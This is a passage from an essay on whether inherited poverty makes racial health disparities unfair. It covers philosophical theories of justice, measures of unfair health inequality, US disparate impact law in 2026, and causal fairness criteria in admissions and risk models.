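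The spurious effect was the hardest to reduce for schizophrenia. Selecting variables for both accuracy and similarity between the groups removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy, but left a spurious effect of 6.3 points. Reducing it to 4.2 points lowered accuracy from 0.759 to 0.698. The confounders were gender and how often patients used health care. Kashyap and colleagues treat health care use as a rough stand-in for social conditions and access to care, but patients may also visit less often if doctors have treated them badly because of their race. In that case, some of this spurious effect is an indirect effect of race, and a hospital trying to remove only the effects of race would leave it in place.

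## Whether inherited socioeconomic disadvantage is unfair

Splitting a health gap into parts can show how much of it comes from poverty at birth, but not whether that part is unfair. Philosophers and economists answer that question differently because they disagree about what makes any inequality unfair.

Two hypothetical people make the answers easier to compare. Ruth is Black. Banks refused her grandparents a mortgage because of their race, so the family had no house to pass on, and Ruth was born poor. Tom is White. His grandparents lost their savings when the local mine closed, and he was born equally poor in the same damp building. No teacher, employer or doctor treats either of them differently because of race. Both develop heart disease at fifty because of the conditions they grew up in. Ruth's illness arises through the back-door path $R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S \rightarrow Y$, in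 which historical exclusion leads to childhood poverty and then to heart disease.

### Discrimination and unjust history

Someone who objects only to discrimination would say that neither Ruth nor Tom has a complaint. The banks wronged Ruth's grandparents, but nobody has discriminated against Ruth. This view has the advantage of tying unfairness to a particular act and wrongdoer. But it also implies that a wrong can stop mattering while its harm continues, just because the person now harmed is two generations younger.

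A broader idea of discrimination includes indirect discrimination, which requires no intent. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many American hospitals that served diverse, poorer city populations closed or moved to the suburbs. In *History, Hospitals, and Health Disparities* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Brian Hutler argues that many of these moves were indirect discrimination, and that courts should have used existing federal law to prevent them or find another remedy. If Ruth's local hospital had left in this way, she would have a complaint, but it would be about the hospital rather than her childhood poverty.

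The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's theory can condemn inherited poverty, even though he was not an egalitarian. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) explains that Nozick thought judging a distribution of wealth requires knowing whether its history was free of extortion, robbery and slavery. Poverty that goes back to slavery or stolen land fails this test. A bank's refusal to lend is less clear, since libertarians usually let lenders choose their customers. Tom's poverty passes the test because nobody robbed his grandparents. Nozick's view depends more than any other in this debate on what happened at the start of the back-door path.

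### Circumstances and effort

Many egalitarians think the start of the path matters much less. John Rawls argued that the families and talents people are born with are a matter of luck and so morally arbitrary. The economist John Roemer built a theory of equal opportunity on a similar idea. He distinguishes circumstances, which are things beyond a person's control that influence how their life goes, such as their parents' education and perhaps their own biology, from effort, which covers the choices for which society holds them responsible. He considers differences unfair if they are due to circumstances but acceptable if they are due to effort.

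Childhood poverty is clearly a circumstance, so Ruth and Tom have the same claim to compensation, regardless of whether race, a bank or a mine caused the poverty. Race can also be a circumstance if it affects people's outcomes, but in this example it affects Ruth only through the poverty she shares with Tom.

People who agree that bad luck at birth deserves compensation can still disagree about how much. Ronald Dworkin proposed imagining people who know their preferences but not their circumstances, and who can buy insurance against an unlucky birth. Roemer and Trannoy show that this insurance can have a perverse result. Suppose Andrea and Bob have $90,000 between them, and Bob has a disability that lets him get only half as much well-being from any sum of money as Andrea. If people in the insurance market are moderately averse to risk, they will arrange for Andrea to have $60,000 and Bob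 $30,000, because money would do them more good if they turned out to be Andrea. Bob gets the larger share only if they are much more averse to risk.

Roemer doesn't use the insurance market and instead looks for the policy that most helps people in the worst circumstances. He and Trannoy let each society decide what its members are responsible for. This avoids solving the problem of free will, but a society could then blame poor people for a great deal. Poverty at birth is still easy to classify as a circumstance, since a newborn has made no choices, but the habits people form while growing up poor are harder to classify.

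### Direct unfairness and the fairness gap

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as effort, its influence can be hard to separate from that of circumstances. The table shows how many healthy years people can expect in an invented society.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Good circumstances | 80 | 75 |
| Bad circumstances | 75 | 60 |

People who make little effort lose 5 healthy years in good circumstances and 15 in bad ones. For example, smoking might do more damage to someone who grew up breathing damp air.

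Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2009), in *Unfair inequalities in health and health care*, proposed two ways to measure the unfair part of such inequality. Let $h(c, e)$ be the health of someone with circumstances $c$ and effort $e$. The first measure, direct unfairness, sets everyone's effort to the same reference level $\tilde{e}$ and looks at the inequality that remains in

$$h(c_i, \tilde{e}).$$

The gap between good and bad circumstances is $80 - 75 = 5$ years when high effort is the reference and $75 - 60 = 15$ years when low effort is the reference. Both figures are correct, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

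The second measure is the fairness gap. It keeps each person's actual effort and compares their health with what it would be in reference circumstances $\tilde{c}$:

$$h(c_i, e_i) - h(\tilde{c}, e_i).$$

If good circumstances are the reference, a person in bad circumstances has a gap of −5 years with high effort and −15 with low effort. Everyone in good circumstances has a gap of zero.

Brunori, Davillas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Model-based Recursive Partitioning to Estimate Unfair Health Inequalities in the United Kingdom* that each measure fully respects a different principle. Under the compensation principle, people who make the same effort should have the same health, whatever their circumstances. Direct unfairness can miss violations of this principle. Suppose people in bad circumstances who make a high effort also had 80 healthy years. Direct unfairness would then be zero with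 high effort as the reference, although those who make a low effort would still lose 15 years to their circumstances. The fairness gap would include those 15 years.

Under the reward principle, a measure of unfairness should ignore differences that come from effort. The fairness gap can violate this principle. Two people in the same bad circumstances have gaps of 5 and 15 years only because their effort differs. No measure can fully satisfy both principles unless circumstances and effort affect health independently. If the bottom row of the table were 75 and 70, for instance, circumstances would account for a 5-year difference at either level of effort, and the two measures would give the same result.

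In *Inequity in the face of death*, García-Gómez, Schokkaert and colleagues (2012) found this kind of interaction in Dutch data on 12,484 people aged 40 and over. Less educated people were more likely to die during the study, and the difference was larger at older ages. When the researchers treated age as a legitimate source of difference and education as illegitimate, they therefore measured more inequity with the fairness gap than with direct unfairness.

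In British data, Brunori and colleagues found that unfair inequality made up a substantial share of the health differences they could explain, whichever measure and reference values they used. But most studies of this kind leave a lot unexplained. When García-Gómez and colleagues also counted bad luck that even prudent people cannot avoid as unfair, it outweighed every other source of inequity.

The fairness gap seems better for measuring how many years Ruth and Tom lost to poverty. If both smoke, they lost 15 years, and the 5-year figure describes people with different habits. Direct unfairness is more useful to a government that wants to compare social groups without the result depending on who smokes.

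### Effort shaped by upbringing

Ruth and Tom may smoke because nearly every adult in their building did. Suppose 80% of people in good circumstances make a high effort, compared with 40% in bad circumstances. The average number of healthy years is then

$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 75 = 79$$

in good circumstances and

$$0.4 \times 75 + 0.6 \times 60 = 66$$

in bad ones, a gap of 13 years.

The political philosopher Brian Barry held that effort counts in full, whatever its origin. On this view, the unfair part is what people in bad circumstances lose compared with people who make the same effort in good circumstances. The average loss is

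$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 15 = 11$$

years. The other 2 years are acceptable, because they come from the lower share of people making a high effort. (With bad circumstances as the reference, the unfair part would be 7 years and the acceptable part 6.)

Roemer treats how common high effort is within a group as one of the group's circumstances, since no member chose it. He therefore judges people's effort by how it ranks among those who share their circumstances. Years of schooling, for example, are a poor measure of how hard someone tried unless one knows how much schooling was normal where they grew up. The next table compares people at the same rank, breaking ties in effort at random.

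| Rank within own group | Good circumstances | Bad circumstances | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Next 40% | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Bottom 20% | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Average | 79 | 66 | 13 |

All 13 years are now unfair. Someone in the middle of the disadvantaged group makes little effort in absolute terms, but Roemer considers them as accountable as someone in the middle of the other group who makes a lot.

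Roemer would not fix this by making healthy people sicker. If $v^t(\pi, \varphi)$ is the outcome at rank $\pi$ in group $t$ under policy $\varphi$, the best policy maximises

$$\int_0^1 \min_t v^t(\pi, \varphi)\, d\pi.$$

At each rank, only the group that does worst counts. Here people in bad circumstances do worse at every rank, so the best policy is the one that raises their average the most from 66 years, as long as they remain the worst off at every rank.

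Bricard, Jusot and colleagues (2013), in *Inequality of Opportunities in Health and the Principle of Natural Reward*, use smokers' sons to illustrate the dispute. Barry would hold them as responsible for smoking as anyone else's sons, while Roemer would hold them less responsible. They then tested how much this difference matters, using a survey of 20,946 people aged 50 to 80 in 13 European countries. The survey covered self-rated health, health-related behaviour, and childhood conditions such as the main earner's occupation, the number of books at home, and periods of hunger.

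For Barry's view, they estimated the effects of childhood circumstances and behaviour on health together. For Roemer's, they first removed the part of behaviour that childhood circumstances predict. The two estimates of the effect of circumstances have a simple relationship:

$$\alpha_{\text{Roemer}} = \alpha_{\text{Barry}} + \beta\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of circumstances on behaviour and $\beta$ is the effect of behaviour on health. The product is the harm that a poor childhood does by way of habits.

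Across Europe, circumstances accounted for almost 50% of the health inequality due to circumstances and behaviour on Barry's view, and 57.5% on Roemer's. The choice between the two views made little difference in France, Spain or Sweden, but more in other countries, including Belgium, Italy, Germany and Denmark. Bricard and colleagues also report an earlier French study by Jusot, Tubeuf and Trannoy, in which circumstances accounted for about 46% of health inequality on either view.

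These results suggest that most of the harm from a poor childhood does not pass through lifestyle, so people who disagree about responsibility can still agree that much of the inequality is unfair. But the estimates may understate their disagreement. If poor childhoods lead to unhealthy habits that the survey did not record, the harm from those habits is counted as a direct effect of childhood.

Roemer's view fits the question about inherited poverty better than Barry's. Poverty harms children partly by making bad habits more likely, and a measure that leaves this out understates what poverty did to them. Barry is still right that adults can make choices, and a doctor who treats Ruth as unable to stop smoking does not help her.

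### Whether patients' preferences are allowable

The same problem arises with patients' preferences. *Unequal Treatment* defines disparities to exclude differences in care that come from preferences, which makes preferences allowable. Suppose 10% of privileged patients and 30% of marginalised patients decline an operation, and everyone who wants it gets it. The resulting difference of 20 percentage points in operation rates is a disparity only if preferences are non-allowable.

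Dworkin would generally hold people responsible for preferences they identify with, but not for addictions or compulsions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed. Roemer and Trannoy describe his example of someone who grows up poor and comes to dislike education because a lack of resources made it hard to succeed at school. Cohen would not hold this person responsible for the resulting low wage, even if they identify with that dislike. A patient might similarly avoid hospitals because relatives received poor care there.

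A surgeon still should not operate on someone who refuses, but can respect the refusal without accepting the reasons behind it as fair. Preferences can therefore be allowable when judging the decision to operate but non-allowable when judging the resulting gap in health. Jackson treats diabetes this way in the blood pressure example. If distrust explains the refusals, the hospital can try to earn patients' trust. If fully informed patients refuse out of religious conviction, the case for treating their preferences as allowable in both comparisons is stronger.

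Researchers who count differences due to preferences as unfair may be using a different definition of unfairness. *A three-stage approach to measuring health inequalities and inequities* compares two definitions. Health differences due to smoking, body weight and exercise are legitimate under equal opportunity but illegitimate under policy amenability, which is based on whether policy could change a factor. Differences due to income and education are illegitimate under both.

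### Rawlsian justice and health

Rawls's own theory is about institutions more than individual effort. He wanted society to secure basic liberties first, and then to arrange its institutions so that the people with the fewest primary goods have as much as possible. Primary goods are things, such as income, that are useful for almost any plan of life. The philosopher Norman Daniels extended the theory to medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health*, he argued that people are entitled to health care because good health helps preserve their fair share of opportunity.

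Medical care alone cannot remove health inequalities. Daniels, Kennedy and Kawachi (1999), in *Why justice is good for our health*, point out that health still varies with social position in countries where everyone has access to care. They also cite comparisons between countries in which more unequal societies had steeper differences in health, so that middle-income people in those societies could be less healthy than poorer people in a more equal one. In a later exchange in the *Boston Review*, Daniels and colleagues concluded that justice "upstream" of the health care system requires fair distributions of liberty, opportunity and basic resources, which would also reduce health inequalities.

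On this account, the poverty that Ruth and Tom were born into is unfair if it violates Rawls's principles, regardless of how their families became poor. It would violate them if society could have arranged things better for families like theirs.

Anand and Peter, in *Equal Opportunity*, find two arguments for calling a health inequality unjust, and think they are in tension. The first is that the inequality deprives people of opportunity. The second is that it results from an unjust distribution of other goods, which depends on facts about what causes illness. If a society followed Rawls's principles perfectly and poorer children still grew up less healthy, the inequality would not be unjust under the second argument, but might still be under the first. Comparisons between countries cannot rule this case out, because unequal societies differ from equal ones in many other ways that affect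 health.

The tension matters less for inherited poverty in the United States. Segregation there restricted people's liberties and opportunities as well as their income, so the resulting illness would be unjust under both arguments.

### Structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that social arrangements can be unjust even when nobody in them does anything wrong. Her best-known example is a single mother who faces homelessness after her landlord sells the building. The landlord, the letting agents and her employer all follow accepted rules, but together those rules leave many people like her unable to find a home they can afford. Young held that the injustice lies in the mother's social position and would exist whoever was in that position.

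Madison Powers and Ruth Faden connect this kind of injustice more directly to health. In an early essay, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Healthcare*, they asked when differences in the care minorities receive, and in its outcomes, matter morally. In their 2019 book *Structural Injustice*, they describe unfair patterns of advantage and power that undermine basic parts of well-being, including health. Jackson and colleagues draw on that book in treating disparity as broader than legal discrimination. They include marginalisation, within and across generations, that restricts people's chances of a reasonably good life.

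Both Ruth and Tom have a complaint under these theories, because their society ties children's health to their parents' wealth. The complaint would stand even if the mine's owners and the landlord of the damp building obeyed the law. The back-door path represents what Young had in mind fairly well, because it passes through rules and institutions and does not require a prejudiced person at the end.

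A structural account also explains differences between groups, which explanations of individual cases leave out. In his essay, Hutler applies the philosopher Sally Haslanger's work to COVID-19. Diabetes or lack of insurance may be enough to explain why one patient became severely ill, but explaining why severe illness was more common among Black and Hispanic patients across the country requires describing the practices and constraints that made diabetes and lack of insurance more common among them. *Justice and the racial dimensions of health inequalities* (2022) makes a similar argument about Britain, where racial inequalities in the pandemic were foreseeable because their causes were an ordinary part of how society worked.

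The weakness of these theories is that "structure" can cover almost anything. Hutler accepts that structural racism makes racial health disparities unjust, but he thinks saying so is only a first step because it does not identify the particular events and institutions someone must know about to design a remedy. He therefore studies hospital relocations.

### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarians hold the simpler view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever path led to the disadvantage. Ruth and Tom are equally badly off, so on this view they have equally strong claims to help, and they would have had the same claims if an earthquake had made their families poor.

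Prioritarianism is appealing partly because it avoids a problem with valuing equality for its own sake. In *Why health-related inequalities matter*, Alex Voorhoeve discusses two patients who each need a kidney transplant to survive. If there is only one kidney, one patient lives and the other dies, which is an unfair inequality. If there is no kidney, both die and the inequality disappears. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the second outcome is in one way better, though worse overall. The philosopher Derek Parfit found this hard to believe. A prioritarian doesn't have to say it, because the second outcome benefits nobody.

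The view has a drawback. In the table of healthy years, a person who makes a high effort in bad circumstances can expect 75 healthy years, as can a person who makes a low effort in good circumstances. A prioritarian who considers only healthy years gives them the same priority, whereas Roemer and Barry would both say that only the person in bad circumstances has lost years unfairly.

Giving priority to the worst off is therefore a good way for a health service to decide whom to help, but it doesn't explain well what was wrong with Ruth's or Tom's childhood. It also gives no reason to measure differences between racial groups, except to find people who are badly off.

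### What a racial measure adds to class

On several of these views, Ruth and Tom have the same claim. If poverty at birth is unfair to everyone born into it, comparing rich and poor might seem enough, which raises the question of why public health researchers measure racial disparities at all.

Suppose a marginalised group has 100 members and a privileged group has 400. As in the earlier example, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second are born poor, and poverty adds 20 percentage points to the risk of uncontrolled blood pressure.

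| | Marginalised group | Privileged group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born poor | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Extra cases due to poverty | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Born poor if poverty were spread evenly | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Extra cases if poverty were spread evenly | 5.6 | 22.4 | 28 |

Poverty accounts for 8 points of the racial gap in risk. Spreading the same amount of poverty evenly across racial groups would remove those 8 points, and a government that looked only at the racial gap could call this a success. But 140 people would still be born poor, and 28 would still become ill because of it.

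Kawachi, Daniels and Robinson (2005), in *Health Disparities By Race And Class*, argue for measuring health disparities by both race and class. They report that Black Americans were 2.5 times as likely as White Americans to be poor, but that 68% of poor Americans were White. Deaths from heart disease were two to four times as common in the lowest income group as in the highest, a larger gap than between Black and White people with the same income. They cite Vicente Navarro's point that even without racial disparities, most Black Americans would have worse health than the national average because of their class.

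Class does not fully explain racial health disparities, though. The racial gap in low birthweight grows as mothers' education rises, but one would expect it to shrink if race were only a stand-in for poverty. For this reason, Kawachi and colleagues treat race as a separate social position, closer to caste, that can affect health at any income. A racial measure can detect such effects where a comparison of rich and poor would miss them.

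They also object to calling class a confounder of racial differences, because they think race influences class and not the reverse. This argument, like Kaufman and Cooper's similar one, is less convincing for class at birth. But anyone who thinks inherited poverty is unfair has a reason not to adjust for it, whichever causal graph is right.

Kawachi and colleagues think Americans recognise racial inequality as unjust more easily than class inequality. Overt racism plainly violates equal opportunity, while people who believe in social mobility may assume that everyone rises or falls to the class they deserve. Whatever its merits for adults, this assumption cannot justify differences between newborns, because a child born poor has had no chance to rise, even in a society where many people later do.

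None of this distinguishes Ruth's case from Tom's, because race affects Ruth only through her family's poverty. Historical injustice offers the best answer for their case. Both have a claim against being born poor, but Ruth may also have a claim to repair, because her family is poor as a result of a wrong that nobody has put right. In the table, 32 more members of the marginalised group are poor than would be if poverty were spread evenly. A racial measure provides evidence, which a class measure would not, that a past wrong may still be doing harm.

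Soled, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to medicine in *The Case for Health Reparations*, arguing that American physicians and scientists helped create the racial categories used to justify oppression. *A reparatory account of health inequities* (2025) connects racial health inequities in Britain with colonialism. It favours repair that goes beyond a single payment for past wrongs and also tries to prevent their repetition.

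A well-known philosophical objection to claims like Ruth's is that if the banks had lent to her grandparents, they would have lived elsewhere, her parents might never have met, and Ruth would not exist. It is then hard to say that the banks made her worse off. One reply is that her grandparents, and later her parents, were owed compensation, which would have left her parents more to spend on her. Each failure to pay was a new wrong, and those after Ruth's birth harmed a child who already existed. This reply works best when the refusal to compensate has continued into the child's lifetime.

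A claim to repair also need not give Ruth priority over Tom in every setting. A cardiologist with two equally sick patients has good reason to treat them equally. The claim is more relevant to housing or wealth, where her family's loss occurred.

### Whether moral concern depends on exact causes

The argument from history requires some knowledge of causes, which is often hard to get. This became a practical problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites estimates that life expectancy fell between 2018 and 2020 by 3.88 years for Hispanic Americans and 3.25 years for Black Americans, compared with 1.36 years for White Americans. Researchers could not trace every part of those differences to a particular act or policy before deciding whether they were unjust.

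In *Causation and Injustice* (2022), Hutler argues that they did not have to. He agrees that racism caused the disparities, but he thinks a causal link to racism is only one way to explain why they are unjust. He gives four others:

- Health equity may be a demand of justice in its own right.
- Reducing the disparities may be part of repairing past wrongs.
- It may help to remedy structural injustice.
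- It may help to dismantle harmful ideas about race.

Having several grounds for calling a disparity unjust may mean that someone needs less evidence to do so, and may suggest other policies for ending it. Jackson and colleagues cite Hutler to support their view that people can be concerned about a disparity without settling its exact causes, for example because of how it affects a marginalised group's human rights.

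The four grounds require different amounts of evidence about causes. Repair requires evidence that a past wrong contributed to the gap, and a structural remedy requires evidence that social arrangements did. The demand for health equity in its own right requires the least, but it still has to exclude gaps that come only from age. The ground about racial ideas also requires less evidence about the past. If people see a large racial gap in health year after year, some will conclude that the groups differ by nature, and closing the gap would weaken that belief regardless of what first caused the gap.

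Hutler's argument is therefore strongest against the demand to identify exact causes. In Ruth's case, it is enough to know that poverty damaged her health and that segregation helped make families like hers poor. Nobody has to work out how many of her lost years came from the bank's refusal and how many from the damp, or decide whether the causal graph should start with her race or her grandparents'.

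## Who should compensate, and at what stage

A pathway can be unjust without every institution at the end of it having a duty to offset it. Ruth's childhood poverty may be an injustice even if the first employer to read her job application owes her nothing for it. It takes a further argument to show that this employer should compensate her, or that a hospital or the company behind its risk model should.

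### Grounds for assigning the duty

One argument, from causal responsibility, is that whoever caused a harm should repair it. In the earlier blood pressure example, the marginalised group's risk was 13 percentage points higher. Clinicians caused 2 of those points, schools and employers caused 3, and low status at birth accounted for the other 8, so clinicians would owe patients compensation for only the 2 points. The rest of Ruth's claim is against the banks that refused her grandparents, and perhaps the officials who allowed it. The individuals are probably dead, but a bank or a government can outlive its staff and still owe compensation. Tom has little claim under this argument, because nobody broke a rule when the mine closed.

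A second argument is that the duty falls on whoever has the capacity to help. A doctor can lower a patient's blood pressure whatever raised it, so a clinic might owe treatment for all 13 points. A clinic cannot give the patient's family a house, but a government can. But clinics in poor districts often have the least money, and if the duty comes from having poor patients, a rich clinic can avoid it by having few of them. Capacity therefore has to include funds as well as skill, and governments and insurers hold most of the funds.

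The argument from institutional role bases an institution's duties on its purpose. Hospitals exist to treat illness, so a cardiologist owes Ruth and Tom treatment that matches their need and has no reason to ask how either family became poor. An employer's role is narrower, and many people think it ends with judging applicants on their ability to do the job. Governments set the rules for schools, housing and inheritance, so the duty to change those rules is mainly theirs. But these roles are conventions, and an institution can define its own to avoid responsibility.

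A company that sells a risk model has usually caused none of the poverty in its data and has no money to redistribute. As the model's maker, it still has a duty to make accurate predictions for poor patients and to choose the right outcome to predict. A model trained to predict spending, for example, will underestimate the needs of people who could not afford care.

Different parties bear different shares of responsibility under these arguments, and no single argument is enough. Causal responsibility works best for harm that a clinic or employer causes itself. Role and capacity work better for inherited poverty, where the wrongdoers are often gone or never existed. Iris Marion Young held that everyone who takes part in unjust institutions shares responsibility for changing them, and that people with more power to change them have more responsibility. Her view explains why nobody is excused,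 but not how much a particular hospital owes.

### How American law divides the responsibility

Disparate treatment law holds employers liable for their own use of race, and disparate impact law can also hold them liable for passing on a disadvantage that someone else created. The company in *Griggs* lost over its diploma requirement even though it had not run the schools that left fewer Black workers with diplomas.

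*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how disparate impact claims have worked. Workers must show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. The employer therefore doesn't have to compensate workers for growing up poor, but it must not add unnecessary barriers that disproportionately affect people who did.

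The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this second duty. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) employment guidelines were unconstitutional. Its opinion would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. It would also impose a "robust causality requirement", under which workers must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that external factors did not. Segregated schooling is an external factor, so a strict reading could release employers from responsibility for most inherited disadvantage. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw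 its guidelines for review.

The statute has not changed. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises a reply by the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson. They argue that Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, expressly covers disparate impact in its text, and that the opinion does not bind the courts. Workers can therefore still bring these claims in late 2026, though they can expect less help from the government.

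Patients have less protection. Title VI of the same act covers organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but its disparate impact standard came from agency regulations. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Education Department removed the standard from its rules in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department has done the same in a final rule (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A hospital that leaves a poor district for commercial reasons now faces little risk of federal civil rights enforcement unless someone finds evidence of intent to discriminate. Lending law is also in dispute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued in October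 over cuts to the rules on equal access to credit (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

### Compensating when the decision is made

An institution may choose to compensate people when it makes decisions about them, whatever the law requires. A college could reserve places for applicants from poor families, give them extra points or set a lower cut-off for a marginalised group. It could also require its decision rule to satisfy a causal fairness criterion.

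Compensation at this stage takes effect at once, and the decision-maker already controls it. A new housing policy would come too late for Ruth, who applies to college at eighteen. But compensation at this stage helps only people who apply, and whoever loses a place as a result may be someone like Tom. It also does nothing for the lungs of children who are still breathing damp air.

The right adjustment depends on whether a high score leads to help or harm. An insurer that charges poor people more for a high risk score adds to their disadvantage. A clinic might use the same score to compensate them, by offering preventive treatment to everyone whose risk is above 30%. In the earlier example, the score was 40% for people born poor and 20% for everyone else, so the clinic would treat those born poor. If a developer removed family status from the score to satisfy a causal criterion, everyone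 would get the average score for the whole population. The averages were 32% in the marginalised group and 24% in the privileged group, so if these groups were the same size, everyone's score would be 28% and nobody would get the treatment.

### When a causal constraint makes everyone worse off

Colleges face a different problem, because poverty lowers the scores that get people admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, studied what happens when an admissions policy has to satisfy a causal criterion. They imagine a committee that sees each applicant's race and test score and can admit only a fixed share of applicants. The value of admitting someone with data $x$ is

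$$u(x) = E[Y(1) \mid X = x] + \lambda \cdot 1[R = 1].$$

The first term is the chance that the applicant would graduate if admitted. The second adds a bonus $\lambda$ for applicants from the marginalised group. Committee members can disagree about the size of the bonus, as long as it is not negative. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another policy that every committee member prefers.

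The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants. Members of the marginalised group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and their scores. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the researchers calculated the best policy that satisfied each criterion. In every case, another policy would have admitted more marginalised students and also produced more graduates. The most extreme result came from counterfactual fairness, which required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score or race. The same was true when the criterion covered only the path from race through educational opportunities to the test score.

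Under counterfactual fairness, an applicant's chance of admission must equal their average chance across all the scores they might have had in the other group. Suppose the applicant with the best chance has a 90% chance. Nobody's chance is higher, so the average can be 90% only if each of those scores also gives a 90% chance. If this applicant might have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have a 90% chance. Applying the same rule in the other direction gives everyone in the first group a 90% chance too. The college can't admit 90% of applicants, so it has to lower everyone's chance equally until it fits the number of places.

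The argument holds only if the criterion compares applicants who match on all their recorded data and a change of race could lead to any score. The second condition fails if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. If being in the marginalised group lowered each applicant's score by exactly 50 points, the college could set that group's cut-off 50 points lower and be counterfactually fair. The fair formula in the earlier car insurer example worked for the same reason. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, which seems right for test scores.

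Decisions can still use variables that race does not affect, which leads to odd results. If the data also included age, and age had no causal connection with race, the college could admit people by age but would have to ignore their scores. Family status at birth is also usable in the hiring graph. A college could admit only applicants who were born poor, or reject all of them as the earlier lender did, and satisfy the criterion either way.

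Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that covers path-specific fairness and some criteria about outcomes. One of these is counterfactual equalised odds, which requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not. For almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of the criteria the theorem covers is strongly Pareto dominated, because the best policies admit everyone above a cut-off set separately for each group, and such cut-offs would satisfy the criterion only by coincidence. The theorem assumes that committee members rank applicants within each group in the same order and agree on who is worth admitting at all. It also excludes populations in which many applicants have exactly the same value to the committee.

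One reply is that not everyone has these preferences. Someone who thinks an applicant has a right to a decision that does not depend on race may be willing to see fewer students graduate to protect that right. For them, the theorem shows what is lost under the constraint but not that the loss is too great. The better policies may also be unavailable, because they generally set different cut-offs by race, and the Supreme Court largely ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

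Silva defends counterfactual fairness as a filter on information, which suggests another reply. The theorem is about decisions, but Kusner and colleagues proposed their criterion for predictions, so a college's final decisions would not have to satisfy it. That answers the theorem, but anyone who makes this reply also accepts that the criterion is a poor rule for the decision itself.

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) raises the separate concern that the goal can be unfair before anyone adds a constraint. For instance, graduation depends partly on whether students can afford to stay at college, so a committee that tries only to maximise graduates will favour applicants with family money. The paper also finds that causal criteria often permit intuitively unfair policies when the protected attribute has no causal effect on the decision, as when the two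 are linked only by a back-door path through poverty.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend choosing a policy by its expected results and writing any preference for diversity into the goal. They admit that it is hard to estimate those results and to find out what people prefer. This is still the better approach for inherited poverty, because a college that wants to compensate applicants for being born poor can give poverty at birth its own weight in $u(x)$ without first deciding whether race caused it.

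### Equalising education or childhood conditions

Much of the harm from growing up poor occurs before someone applies to college. Jackson and VanderWeele estimated what might happen if the compensation came earlier, in childhood or at school. They used data on Black and White men who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979, and compared their wages, health and history of incarceration up to their early forties. Of the Black men, 48.7% had been poor as children, compared with 9.6% of the White men. They used scores on a military aptitude test as a proxy for what the men had learned.

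Economists had found that much of the racial gap in wages disappears after adjusting for test scores. Childhood poverty might partly explain that result, because it lowers both scores and later wages. The usual solution is to compare men from similar homes, but this treats the racial difference in childhood conditions as if it did not exist. Jackson and VanderWeele wanted to adjust for the influence of childhood status on test scores while keeping the racial difference in childhood poverty in the analysis.

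They fit three regressions. In the first, the racial gap is $\phi_1$, with adjustment only for basic characteristics such as age. In the second, which adds childhood status, the gap is $\gamma_1$ and the effect of childhood status is $\gamma_2$. In the third, which also adds test scores, the gap is $\theta_1$ and the effect of childhood status is $\theta_2$. If Black men had the same overall distribution of test scores as White men, and childhood conditions stayed the same, the remaining gap would be

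$$\theta_1 + \frac{\theta_2}{\gamma_2}(\phi_1 - \gamma_1).$$

The difference $\phi_1 - \gamma_1$ is the part of the gap that comes from childhood status. The fraction $\theta_2/\gamma_2$ is the share of the effect of childhood status that does not pass through test scores, so an intervention on scores cannot remove that share.

Equalising scores only among men from similar homes, as in the earlier account of the wage gap, would leave Black men from poor families with the scores of poor White men. The overall wage gap would then be about −0.22. Equalising scores between the two groups as a whole would reduce it to −0.14. This also removes the back-door path through education, $R \leftarrow H \rightarrow S \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y$, and leaves only the effects of inherited poverty that reach wages in other ways.

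The table gives the gap that would remain after each intervention, with the percentage reduction in brackets. Wages are in logarithms, and health is in standard deviations of a self-reported score. Incarceration figures are odds ratios, so 1 would mean no gap.

| Intervention | Wages | Incarceration | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.41 | 3.54 | −0.14 |
| Equalise childhood status | −0.30 (26%) | 2.39 (45%) | −0.04 (75%) |
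| Equalise test scores | −0.14 (66%) | 1.86 (65%) | −0.02 (85%) |
| Equalise both | −0.11 (74%) | 1.49 (81%) | +0.05 (137%) |
| Equalise years of education | −0.30 (27%) | 3.22 (13%) | −0.11 (16%) |

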